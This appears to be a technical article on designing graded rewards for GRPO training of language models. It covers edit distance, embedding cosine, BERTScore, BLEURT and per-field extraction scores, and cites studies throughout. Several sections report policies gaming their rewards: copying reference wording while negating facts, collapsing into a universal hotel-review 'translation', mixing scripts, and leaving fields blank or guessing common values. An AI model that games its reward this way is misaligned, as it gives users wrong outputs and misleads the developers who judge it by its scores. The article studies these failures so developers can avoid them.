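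Partial credit can slow training even when the near miss really is better than the other wrong answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed which outputs gain probability during training. In their simplest case, each output has its own adjustable number, called a logit, which the model converts into a probability. The logit grows at the rate

probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

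A common output with a fairly good reward can therefore grow faster than a rare one with the best reward. Suppose a policy answers "INV-20481" 60 percent of the time, the correct "INV-20418" 5 percent of the time, and another wrong number 35 percent of the time. If that other number has a `ratio` of 0.20, the logits grow at these rates:

| Output | Probability | Growth with `ratio` | Growth with an exact check |
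|---|---|---|---|
| INV-20481 | 0.60 | +0.141 | −0.030 |
| INV-20418 (correct) | 0.05 | +0.017 | +0.048 |
| The other number | 0.35 | −0.159 | −0.018 |

With `ratio`, the near miss grows eight times as fast as the correct answer. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the correct answer becomes less likely at first, even though it has the highest score. With the exact check, the correct answer becomes more likely from the start.

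Shang and colleagues prove that an output with a mediocre reward can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. A grader can therefore speed up learning by scoring such an output too low, which they call a beneficial error. Their proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, so it doesn't predict how long a language model would be stuck. But in experiments, they also found that rewarding partly correct outputs can hurt when the policy is noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

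This is compatible with what Clay and colleagues found. With an exact check, the policy can't learn an answer it never produces, so a graded score may be the only way to start. Once correct answers appear occasionally, the same partial credit can keep the policy producing near misses. At a success rate of 20 percent, 83 percent of groups of eight attempts contain at least one correct answer, so a graded score adds much less.

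### Other comparisons with exact-match rewards

Results from the larger experiments differ on which kind of reward works best, and these experiments measure similarity by means other than spelling. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) tested a graded reward that reflects how far an answer agrees with the reference. The graded reward consistently beat exact matching across datasets and model sizes. Averaging it with a rule-based check also helped. On general questions, the graded reward gave credit for partly correct answers that the rules rejected. In mathematics, the rules were better at recognizing equivalent answers and corrected mistakes in the graded score.

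That comparison favors partial credit, but exact matching is a weak baseline when correct answers can take many forms. Some of the gain may come from accepting correct answers that are worded differently rather than from giving credit for near misses.

*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) found a small difference in favor of exact matching instead. Its method gives a model further training on the text it is being tested on, with a reward for predicting how that text continues. On 12 tasks with long documents, a model with 760 million parameters averaged 18.0 with an exact-match reward and 17.5 with a reward for similarity between the model's internal representations of the predicted and actual continuations. A half-point difference with one small model is weak evidence, but the graded reward showed no advantage here.

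### When a near miss deserves credit

A misspelled name is often a step toward the right answer. "Siobhan Murphey" has a `ratio` of 0.97 against "Siobhan Murphy", and a reader who knows her will probably recognize the name. This fits OpenAI's contact-details example, which uses a fuzzy match for the name and an exact check for the email address. But "Maria" scores 0.80 against "Mario", so a developer whose records contain many similar names should check names exactly too.

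Partial credit also suits grades on a scale, provided the reward is based on distance along the scale. *MENLO* (2025) trained models to grade how natural a text sounds in 47 languages. The reward for each grade was 1 if it matched the reference grade and 0.5 if it was off by one. Edit distance would have treated a grade of 1 and a grade of 4 as equally far from 5.

A policy that swaps two digits of an invoice number has probably found the right line on the page, while one that returns a phone number hasn't. Early in training, a developer might want to give the first policy more credit. But a nearly correct number is useless to a clerk looking up the invoice, and if it belongs to another customer, it may do more harm than an obvious error.

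## Embedding similarity and its blindness to negation and factual errors

Overlap scores and edit distance penalize a correct answer for using different words from the reference. Embedding similarity largely avoids this. A neural network called an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the grader compares the two lists. A good embedding model gives "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" similar embeddings even though they share no words, but it often gives a sentence and its negation similar embeddings too.

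### How the score works

An embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, which programs treat as the coordinates of a vector. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.

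Developers train most embedding models on pairs of texts that occur together, such as a question and its answer or a headline and its article. Each training step takes a batch of pairs and moves each text's vector toward its partner's and away from the others in the batch. If one pair is about aspirin and the rest are about leases and volcanoes, the topic alone is enough to match the aspirin texts. The model gains little from encoding whether the answer recommends aspirin or forbids it, especially since both kinds of answer appear with similar questions.

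The usual benchmarks do little to correct this. Cao (2025) notes in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that they consist mostly of search, classification and clustering tasks, where topic matters most.

### Negated sentences

Cao compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its own negation. Of nine embedding models, eight put the negation closer to the original, and the ninth had a tie. Four of them scored as follows:

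| Embedding model | Paraphrase | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

This example is worse than average. Across a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated as very similar, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77 percent of the time. For pairs rated as only roughly equivalent, the negation scored higher 52 percent of the time.

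*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a working AI agent system's filter, which used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The filter approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The table shows how often a faithful rewrite scored higher than one that changed the meaning, where guessing would give 50 percent.

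| What the altered rewrite changed | First set of examples | Second set, written separately |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" to "should" | 0% | 12.5% |
| A quantity or unit | 16% | 7% |
| Negation added or removed | 43% | 44% |
| A condition deleted | 48% | 47% |

Embedding similarity therefore handled some other changes in meaning worse than negation. Changing "must" to "should" alters one word and barely changes the embedding, so it can score higher than a faithful rewrite that replaces half the sentence.

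Frias then separated the effects of wording and meaning by building pairs in which paraphrases and reversals shared the same proportion of words with the original. On these pairs, the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase above the reversal 79 to 90 percent of the time, while the filter's own model stayed close to chance. Good embedding models therefore encode negation, but differences in wording usually affect the cosine more. The test sets had only 10 pairs of each kind, and one annotator labeled them. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) also found that only some models could distinguish negation from harmless changes.

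### Numbers, names and roles

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each had two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20 percent stake and a 5 percent stake. Across thirteen embedding models, the correct answer had the higher cosine similarity with the question 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 52.7 percent on the basic version of the test. The best result was 74 percent, by NV-Embed-v2 on numbers like 0.8, while accuracy on four-digit numbers was at chance.

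This task is harder than a grader's because a model has to place 20 above 15, while a grader with a reference answer only has to detect that 5 differs from 20. Frias's results on quantities are closer to the grader's task, and they are no better.

The evidence on swapped names comes from translation metrics, neural networks that score translations. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a case study in which one of these metrics, COMET, was insensitive to numbers and names. Metrics can also be too sensitive to names. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) includes an example in which another metric, BLEURT, gives clearly different scores to two translations that differ only in a basketball player's surname, which Shu and colleagues attribute to rare words.

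The effect of reversed roles on similarity, as in "the professor thanked the engineer" and "the engineer thanked the professor", is harder to judge. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) rebuilt sentence embeddings from a list of which noun was the subject and which was the object. The rebuilt vectors accounted for more than 93 percent of the variation in embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, even for nouns in roles that the method hadn't been fitted on. So the embeddings encode who did what, but their cosine similarity may still fall only slightly when the roles are swapped, because the two sentences share every word and the same topic.

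### What happens in a GRPO group

GRPO uses only the differences within a group, so it doesn't matter that a false answer scores 0.93. It matters which of the other rollouts score less. Here is an illustrative group of three, with cosines in the range that Cao measured:

| Rollout | Cosine | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in different words | 0.88 | −1.36 |
| Correct, almost a copy of the reference | 0.95 | +1.02 |
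| Negated, otherwise almost a copy | 0.93 | +0.34 |

The similarity scores have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of about 0.029. Training makes the false negation, which scores 0.93, more likely and the correct paraphrase, which scores 0.88, less likely. A pass threshold can't fix this, because any cutoff that rejects the negation also rejects the paraphrase.

The correct near-copy is still reinforced most, so a policy that can already answer correctly may just learn to phrase its answers like the reference. The danger is greater when the policy can't reliably answer correctly, because with these scores a correct answer adds 0.02 and using the reference's wording adds about 0.06. A policy that copies the style of the references and guesses at random between "should" and "should not" scores 0.94 on average, while one that always answers correctly in its own words scores 0.88.

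The same embedding reward can improve a policy early in training and damage it later. If a fourth rollout is off topic and scores 0.40, the advantages become +0.40 for the paraphrase, +0.71 for the correct near-copy, +0.62 for the negation and −1.72 for the off-topic answer. Most of the update then trains the policy to stay on topic, and the negation's advantage is only 0.22 higher than the paraphrase's. Once the policy stops going off topic, that gap grows to 1.70 because the standard deviation of the rewards drops, even though the cosines of the other answers haven't changed.

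### Where developers can use it

OpenAI's cosine grader, which uses the embedding model text-embedding-3-large, and Microsoft's version can be used only for evaluations, so developers who want to train with an embedding reward need a less restrictive host, such as Amazon Bedrock, Thinking Machines Lab or Together AI.

OpenAI's custom Python graders can't run an embedding model themselves, because the upload limit is 256 kilobytes and none of the installed packages is for running neural networks. A developer could use the installed scikit-learn package to compute the cosine similarity between two lists of word counts, but that score also measures word overlap.

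The blindness can still do harm at OpenAI despite the restriction. A developer might train on BLEU and use cosine similarity to check whether the policy is gaming BLEU. Both scores are high for a negated near-copy, so the check would miss the error that BLEU encourages. Cosine similarity is also an unreliable test of correctness. Frias tested the answer grader in LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit, which by default accepts any answer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Depending on the embedding model, it accepted between 43 and 85 percent of the wrong answers.

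### Training runs with an embedding reward

Despite these problems, several training runs with an embedding reward have gone well. The explanations for medical-school exam questions that Pappone and colleagues trained with one got the highest ratings of any version they tested. Their similarity reward was

4 × [cos(output, reference) − cos(output, average)]

where "average" is the mean embedding of a sample of texts from the dataset. They subtracted the second cosine because all the explanations resembled one another. If it were the same for every rollout, it would have no effect under GRPO. But it is higher for an explanation that would fit any question, so subtracting it also reduces the reward for stock answers.

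A separate term gave 1 point for an exact match with the right option, so the similarity term didn't have to make the answers correct. Accuracy was about 58 percent whether the reward for explanations came from embedding similarity, ROUGE-L or a language-model judge, and the exact-match term probably accounts for much of that accuracy. The embedding reward improved the explanations, as judged by three models.

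Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used cosine similarity to teach Qwen3-4B Tibetan. They first gave the model supervised training on 5,000 examples, so that it could write the language at all, then switched to GRPO. The embedding model was trained on Chinese and Tibetan sentences with the same meaning.

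Such a model places a Chinese sentence near its Tibetan translation, so the policy could mix the two languages without losing much similarity, and it often did. Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking. They added a reward term that is 1 if the script is consistent and 0 if it is mixed. Its effect is clearest in runs that also rewarded BLEU, where the final similarity was 0.62 with the script check and 0.23 without it.

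With cosine and the script check as the reward, similarity on the translation task rose from 0.56 to 0.72. That is weak evidence by itself, since the training rewarded similarity. But BLEU, which wasn't part of this reward, also rose, from 39.5 to 45.2, and so did ROUGE-L on a headline-writing task.

For translation, GPT-5.2 preferred the output of a model given supervised training on all the data over the GRPO model's, by 59 percent to 34. For headlines, it preferred the GRPO model's output, by 51 percent to 35. This difference fits the pattern so far, because a good headline can be worded in more ways than a good translation. The GRPO translation model also kept more of its Chinese reading ability, with an average benchmark score of 47.0 against 41.8 for the supervised model.

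*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) trained small models to produce outputs with embeddings close to those of a larger model's outputs. This reward rose during training on five tasks, while a right-or-wrong reward mostly stayed near zero. That supports the case for smooth scores, but a rising reward doesn't show that the outputs improved. The paper warns that generic or templated answers could score well.

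### BERTScore

Cosine similarity compresses a whole text into one vector. BERTScore keeps a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), computed in context, and matches them up:

- precision is the average, over the output's tokens, of each one's highest cosine with any reference token
- recall is the same average taken over the reference's tokens
- the score is usually the F-score of the two

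Synonyms get most of the credit of an exact match, so this metric is fairer to paraphrases than ROUGE. But omitting a word still lowers the score only slightly. If an output leaves "not" out of an eight-word reference such as the aspirin sentence, the other seven reference tokens still match almost perfectly. If the best match for "not" has a cosine of 0.5, recall is about 0.94 and the F-score about 0.97. A correct paraphrase whose tokens match at 0.75 on average scores lower, at 0.75.

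Li and colleagues included BERTScore among the rewards in their GRPO experiment. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GPT-4's average rating fell from 3.21 to 2.47, even lower than with ROUGE-L. On the Reddit questions, the share of answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or 5 fell from 49 percent to less than 1 percent. The 3-billion-parameter model's ratings barely changed, going from 3.59 to 3.49 with GPT-4 and from 3.21 to 3.23 with human raters.

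BERTScore rose by about 0.25 while the larger model trained, five times as much as ROUGE-L rose in its own run. Such a large rise with no real change in quality counts as gaming, although it did little harm to the readers of those answers. Nobody has explained why the training harmed the smaller model so much more.

Training on BERTScore caused less trouble in translation. When Yan and colleagues trained an English-to-German model on it, BLEU rose by 0.7 percent and COMET by 4.6 percent. But BERTScore peaked after only 100 steps, which left little time for problems to develop.

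The choice of encoder may also matter. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore as one of its rewards, with an encoder trained to tell whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. That task often depends on words like "not", so the training may make the encoder more sensitive to negation.

### BLEURT and other learned metrics

BLEURT is a learned metric, made by training BERT, an early language model, to predict human ratings of a translation from the translation and a reference. Shu and colleagues asked whether training a translation model on BLEURT would improve its translations or only teach it to exploit the metric. For each sentence, their method takes 10 candidate translations and raises the probability of the one with the highest BLEURT score relative to the one with the lowest.

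| Into English from | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

Human raters found little difference between the new and old Japanese translations, even though the BLEU score had dropped by 8 points, which would normally mean a much worse system. On coverage, meaning how much of the content survived, the new translation won 22 percent of comparisons and lost 20 percent. It did slightly worse on adequacy, or closeness in meaning, with 26 percent wins and 29 percent losses.

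Shu and colleagues concluded that BLEURT training improves coverage because, across German, Russian and Japanese combined, the new translations won 23 percent of comparisons and lost 17 percent. With 50 sentences per language, that is a lead of about nine sentences out of 150, which could easily be chance. A model trained on smoothed BLEU had a similar lead over the original in coverage (22 to 16) and a larger one in adequacy (26 to 16, compared with 24 to 22 for BLEURT). The experiment is good evidence that a large fall in BLEU can be harmless, but weak evidence that BLEURT is a better reward.

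Yan and colleagues trained translation models on seven learned and unlearned scores in six language directions. When BLEURT was the reward for English to German, BLEURT rose by 15 percent while BLEU fell to zero. The model translated unrelated sentences as a garbled German hotel review that praised the location and the helpful staff. Two nearly identical versions of this review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations.

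Yan and colleagues call such an output a *universal translation*, because BLEURT scores it highly against any reference. It scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the single letter "a". They traced the wording to the training data, which contained many hotel reviews. BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, also had a universal translation, which was the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

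These outputs are worse than a negated near-copy because the policy can produce them without using the prompt. It would also be hard to recover from them with GRPO, because a group of identical hotel reviews has no differences in reward to learn from.

A learned metric can be safe on one kind of text but have a serious loophole on another, which helps reconcile the two experiments. Training with BLEURT collapsed for English to German and English to Chinese but stayed stable in all three directions into English, and Shu and colleagues only translated into English. They also used an earlier version of BLEURT.

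Yan and colleagues stopped the collapse either by adding back the likelihood loss, with 40 to 60 percent of the weight on the reward, or by combining BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, which didn't share BLEURT's loophole. After either combination, the test translations were as varied as the human ones. The study had no human ratings, though, so a fault shared by all its metrics would have gone unnoticed.

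### Adding a check for contradictions

An obvious fix is an *entailment model*, which takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the illustrative group, a grader could set the score to 0 whenever the output contradicts the reference. The two correct answers would then score 0.88 and 0.95 and the false one 0, giving advantages of +0.62, +0.79 and −1.41.

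This depends on whether the entailment model is accurate on the text in question. On Frias's first set of instructions, one such model ranked faithful and altered rewrites correctly 83 percent of the time. On the separately written set, its accuracy was 53 percent, and the margin of error included chance. Developers should therefore test an entailment model on their own data before building it into a reward.

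Another approach is to improve the embeddings. Cao gave more weight to the dimensions that helped rank paraphrases above negations. This raised the average accuracy on simple negations from 77 to 82 percent, and on a harder test with antonyms and three options from 59 to 75 percent, using 500 examples. Correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains an encoder on sets of sentences that include negated and hedged versions. Either method should reduce the number of groups in which a false answer is reinforced, but neither paper used its embeddings as a reward.

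When an answer depends on one number, name or yes-or-no decision, a simpler approach is for the policy to put that item in its own field and for the reward function to check it exactly, as Pappone and colleagues did with the exam answers. Cosine similarity can then score the explanation.

A developer can measure the remaining risk before training. For each of perhaps 50 references, someone writes a correct paraphrase and a false near-copy, and the developer counts how often the false one scores higher. It helps if that person didn't design the grader. When Frias corrected the cosine for the number of shared words, the corrected score was 75 percent accurate on the examples used to fit it but 53 percent on examples written separately.

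## Partial credit per field and guessing the commonest value

In *structured extraction*, a model reads a document and fills in a fixed list of fields, such as an invoice's supplier, date and total. As Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) explain in *ExtractBench*, a benchmark of 370 business documents, the customer lists the fields in a schema that applies to every document of the same type. If a document has no answer for a field, the model must return null, meaning empty.

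The obvious grader checks each field against the reference and averages the results, so an output with nine of ten fields right scores 0.9. *Extract-0* (2025) uses such an average as its training reward and gives zero to outputs that aren't valid JSON or lack a required field. There is a good case for this *per-field credit*, because nine correct fields save a clerk most of the typing, and GRPO can still learn from the score differences within a group of imperfect outputs.

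Many fields have one value that is right for most documents. A policy can give that value without reading the document, which is called *base-rate guessing*.

### What a policy can earn without reading

Suppose a schema has ten fields. Six are optional and empty in 90 percent of documents. Two are categories, such as the currency, whose commonest value covers 70 percent of documents. The last two, such as the invoice number and the total, are different every time. A policy that always leaves the six optional fields empty and always gives the commonest categories earns, on average,

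(6 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.68

These numbers are realistic. *VAREX* (2026), another extraction benchmark, has a median of 11 fields per document and scores each field by exact match. *One state, many questions* (2026) used a language model to extract 17 fields from 8,138 pathology reports. Of these reports, 67 percent gave a tumor grade, but only 20 percent mentioned necrosis (dead tissue), 12 percent mitotic activity (dividing cells) and 3 percent lymphocytic infiltrate (immune cells in the tumor).

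If the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.68 early in training, the policy may only have learned which fields are usually empty, so a reward of 0.68 doesn't show that it has learned to read invoices.

### When an empty field pays better than trying

A policy that can read may still earn more by leaving a field empty. Let q be the share of documents that contain a value for the field. When the value is there, a policy that looks for it extracts it correctly with probability a. When it isn't there, the policy makes a false entry with probability f. With one point for a correct field, the expected scores are

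always leaving the field empty: 1 − q

looking for a value: qa + (1 − q)(1 − f)

Looking pays only if

qa > (1 − q)f

For an optional field with q = 0.1 and a = 0.7, the left side is 0.07 and the right side is 0.9f. Any false-entry rate above 7.8 percent makes the empty answer pay better. The same formula gives these limits for the pathology fields, again assuming that the policy finds 70 percent of the values:

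| Field | Reports with a value | Leaving it empty pays better if false entries exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor grade | 67% | Never |
| Necrosis | 20% | 17.5% |
| Mitotic activity | 12% | 9.5% |
| Lymphocytic infiltrate | 3% | 2.2% |

A reward can rise this way while the output becomes less useful. Suppose a policy gets 80 percent of the categories and 70 percent of the invoice numbers and totals right, and has a false-entry rate of 10 percent on the optional fields. It scores 0.828, but if it stops filling in the optional fields, its score rises to 0.840 even though it now misses every value that belongs in them.

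For a categorical field, reading the invoice scores higher than always guessing the most common value only if the reading is correct more often than that guess. If 70 percent of the invoices are in dollars, a policy that reads the currency correctly 65 percent of the time would score higher by answering "USD" every time.

These comparisons assume the policy behaves the same way on every document. A better policy decides case by case, filling in a value when that value is more likely to be correct than an empty answer is. A policy that recognizes clear evidence will therefore keep extracting values in clear cases and leave the field empty only in doubtful ones.

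Whether that is a loss depends on the user. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in an unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, distinguish omission, which loses true information, from hallucination, which puts false information into a company's records. Either error loses one point under per-field credit. An accountant may accept a few gaps in exchange for fewer invented tax numbers, but a researcher looking for rare findings in pathology reports would not.

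Some pressure to leave fields empty is also useful at first. Zhang and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms. A policy that starts out doing this has a high f, and training it to leave more fields empty corrects that error before it begins to suppress correct entries.

### How the pull crosses from one document to another

GRPO compares a rollout only with other rollouts for the same document, but the blanks in other documents still matter because every document trains the same weights. An update that makes the policy less likely to fill in a field on one invoice usually makes it less likely to fill in that field on others.

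Suppose the policy leaves an optional field empty in 15 of 16 rollouts and looks for a value in the other one. Assume that the rollouts are otherwise equally good, that q and a are 0.1 and 0.7 as before, and that f is 10 percent. Among 1,000 documents, there are four outcomes:

- In 70 documents, the attempt finds the right value and the 15 empty answers are wrong. The attempt gets an advantage of +3.87.
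- In 30 documents, the attempt finds the wrong value. All 16 rollouts score 0, so nothing changes.
- In 90 documents, there is no value and the attempt makes a false entry. It gets an advantage of −3.87.
- In 810 documents, there is no value and the attempt correctly ends with an empty field. All 16 rollouts score 1, so nothing changes.

With 90 pushes against looking and 70 in favor, the policy becomes less likely to look. The two numbers would be equal at a false-entry rate of 7.8 percent, the same limit as before.

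The advantage of 3.87 is large because the attempt is rare. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the same figure for one correct rollout in a group of 16, and an advantage of 1 when half the group is correct. The paper adds that GRPO amplifies rare successes whether or not they come from reasoning. On a category field, a rollout that correctly guesses a rare value gets the same large advantage as one that reads the value from the input.

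Amplification can't help once the policy stops trying to extract a value. If the policy looks for the value in only 1 percent of rollouts, 85 percent of groups of 16 contain no attempt, so GRPO can't reinforce extraction in those groups. This would make a collapse hard to reverse.

The frequency of each kind of prompt affects GRPO training. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on 4,000 prompts from four domains: mathematics, film reviews, factual questions and science questions. The domains had equal shares in one run, and a single domain made up 75 percent of the prompts in each of the others. Every skewed run beat the balanced run on the domain it favored but had a lower average over the five tests, between 45.80 and 46.43 compared with 46.74. These differences are small, come from single runs and concern domains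 instead of answers, but they are in the direction expected from shared weights.

### Where policies collapsed and where they didn't

The clearest example of collapse comes from classification, which is like extraction with a single field. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to predict from hospital records whether a patient would be readmitted. The reward was +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. In the training data, 22 percent of patients were readmitted, so always predicting "no" would be right 78 percent of the time.

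When trained without balancing the two classes, the policy predicted readmission for only 6 percent of patients. Even if all those predictions had been right, it would have missed almost three-quarters of the readmissions. Its macro-F1, which averages the F-scores of the rare and common classes with equal weight, fell from 0.620 before reinforcement learning to 0.586 after it. With balanced classes, it rose to 0.652.

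A separate model scored how well each policy's explanations agreed with the evidence in the record. The collapsed policy also did better on this measure, scoring 0.080 against 0.057 for the balanced one, so a developer who relied on it would have picked the worse policy. The paper attributes the difference to the negative predictions, which are easier to support.

The same training without balancing did no harm on two other datasets:

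| Dataset | Smallest class | Macro-F1, balanced | Macro-F1, not balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 22% | 0.652 | 0.586 |
| Claims about contracts | 11% | 0.851 | 0.857 |
| Acceptance of scientific papers | 37% | 0.825 | 0.823 |

Skew alone doesn't predict collapse, since the contract data had the rarest class. A better explanation is that a contract's text usually shows whether a claim about it is true, while a hospital record can't show what will happen after the patient leaves. When reading the document rarely gives a confident answer, the most common value is often the best guess, and the condition for a single document predicts that the policy will use it.

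Among extraction studies, the closest match to the ten-field example is *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO on a model for receipts. The reward was averaged over 19 fields, many of them often empty; a restaurant receipt, for instance, has no place of departure. Each field earned up to 1 for a correct value, 0.3 for correctly being left empty, 0 for a missed value and −0.5 for a false entry. Wang, Zhan and colleagues kept the reward for empty fields low so that the policy wouldn't learn to output empty strings everywhere.

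After supervised training, GRPO raised the overall F1 of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.774 to 0.795 and of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.772 to 0.779. The fine-tuned 4B model missed 849 values and invented 248. That could be a mild form of the pull toward empty fields, but we can't tell without the same counts for the model before GRPO. The F1 score also credits correct empty fields, so some of the gain may come from leaving more fields blank.

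A 2-billion-parameter model collapsed, from 0.650 to 0.447, but this looks like ordinary instability rather than a result of guessing the most common value. Its reward rose at first, then fell sharply after about 220 steps as the policy drifted far from its starting point. Guessing the most common value would have kept the reward up.

Per-field credit also worked for medical reports. *MedRepBench* (2025) rewarded a model for the share of reference values it recovered from each report. Each test had five fields: name, result, unit, normal range and whether the result was abnormal. Training on 800 reports raised average recall by 6 percent over the supervised model. Guessing can earn only part of this reward, because recall gives no credit for empty fields and the model has to read the test results. As with ROUGE recall, though, extra entries don't lower the reward, and the 6 percent gain was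 measured in recall, which the training rewarded directly.

### What the usual remedies change

A remedy can lower the score of a constant output without increasing the incentive to look for a value. The table shows the two effects separately for the ten-field example, with a = 0.7 throughout.

| Scoring | Constant output earns | Leaving an optional field empty pays better if false entries exceed |
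|---|---|---|
| One point per correct field | 0.68 | 7.8% |
| Correct empty field pays 0.3, false entry costs 0.5 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| Correct empty field pays 0.3, false entry costs nothing | 0.30 | 26% |
| All ten fields must be right | 0 | 7.8% |
| F1 on non-empty fields | 0.42 | 8.3%, for a policy with an F1 of 0.8 |
| One point per field, without documents where all six optional fields are empty | 0.61 | 19% |

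Wang and colleagues gave less credit for correct empty fields. If a correct empty field scores e and a false entry scores z, looking for a value raises the expected reward when qa > (1 − q)f(e − z). With their settings, e − z is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, hardly less than the 1 of plain per-field credit, so the penalty for false entries cancels most of the effect of the lower credit. The penalty may still be right for receipts, where an invented amount is harmful, but a developer worried about missed values should look at e − z and not only at e.

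**Requiring all fields to be right** gives a constant output no reward, because it can't match the invoice number or the total. But it doesn't change the choice for a single optional field. If the other nine fields are right with probability k, independently of this one, both sides of the condition are multiplied by k and the limit stays at 7.8 percent. A policy that reads only the invoice number and the total, and guesses the other eight fields, would still get the full reward on 0.9⁶ × 0.7² = 26 percent of documents.

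The stricter rule also makes rewards rarer. *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (2026) reports both scores for heart-scan reports with 52 variables each:

| Model | Variables right | Reports with all 52 right |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own model | 99.65% | 89.55% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.07% | 49.09% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.91% | 3.18% |

If errors were spread evenly, GPT-OSS-20B would have got only about 12 percent of reports fully right. It did better than that, so its errors must be concentrated in a minority of reports. This makes the all-or-nothing reward less sparse than expected from the number of fields, and a model at that level could learn from it. For the Llama model, at most 23 percent of groups of eight would contain a success, and probably far fewer, since its successes are likely concentrated in the easy reports too.

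**F1 on non-empty fields** is the ROUGE-1 F-score with field values in place of words, and it ignores correct blanks. The constant output fills in only the two category fields and gets an average of 1.4 right per document, while the reference has an average of 4.6 non-empty fields. Pooled over many documents, its F1 is therefore 2 × 1.4 / (2 + 4.6) = 0.42.

The padding rule also applies to F1, so an extra entry raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above half the policy's F1. A weak policy with an F1 of 0.42 should fill in any field where it has more than a 21 percent chance of being right, which encourages it to invent values. At an F1 of 0.8, the threshold rises to 40 percent. At that score, if the policy writes something whenever a value is present, the limit on false entries is 8.3 percent, close to the limit under plain per-field credit. F1 therefore protects weak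 policies from collapsing into blanks but gives strong ones little protection. *ProUIE* (2026) combines F1 with a penalty for producing too many or too few items, which should limit invented values.

Developers also need to check what a given F1 score counts. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, returning null for a blank field earns credit, so always returning null would score well on forms with mostly blank fields.

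Subtracting the score earned by always guessing each field's most common value has no effect on GRPO training, because the same number is subtracted from every rollout's reward in a group. The subtraction is useful on a chart, where it helps show how much a policy has improved on constant guessing. If constant guessing earns 0.68, a policy at 0.75 has achieved (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 22 percent of the possible improvement.

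**Weighting rare values** often has no effect either. OpenAI advises developers whose data are skewed to "balance the set or up‑weight rare cases", as if the two were interchangeable. Under GRPO, they aren't. Suppose a grader pays five times as much on documents whose correct category is rare. All the rollouts for a document have the same correct category, so the weight multiplies every score in the group by the same constant c, and

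(c × rᵢ − c × m) / (c × s) = (rᵢ − m) / s

Weighting one of several fields has an effect because the other fields' scores aren't scaled with it. But the weight cancels out in any group whose rollouts differ only in that field.

One way to make a prompt's weight count is to drop the division by s, as *DISCO Balances the Scales* does. It multiplies the scores by one weight that grows as the prompt's domain gets rarer and another that grows with the prompt's difficulty. In the four skewed runs, the small model averaged 47.8 with this method and 46.2 with ordinary GRPO. Some of the gain may come from the change in normalization and the difficulty weight. On average, a rarity weight that grew with the logarithm of rarity worked better than one proportional to rarity.

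The other way is to apply the weight to the advantages computed from the scores, or to the loss itself. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs instead of using GRPO, weights each example's loss by the rarest label it contains. Customers can do the same with GRPO if they write their own training loop, as at Thinking Machines Lab or Together AI, but not if they only supply a grader.

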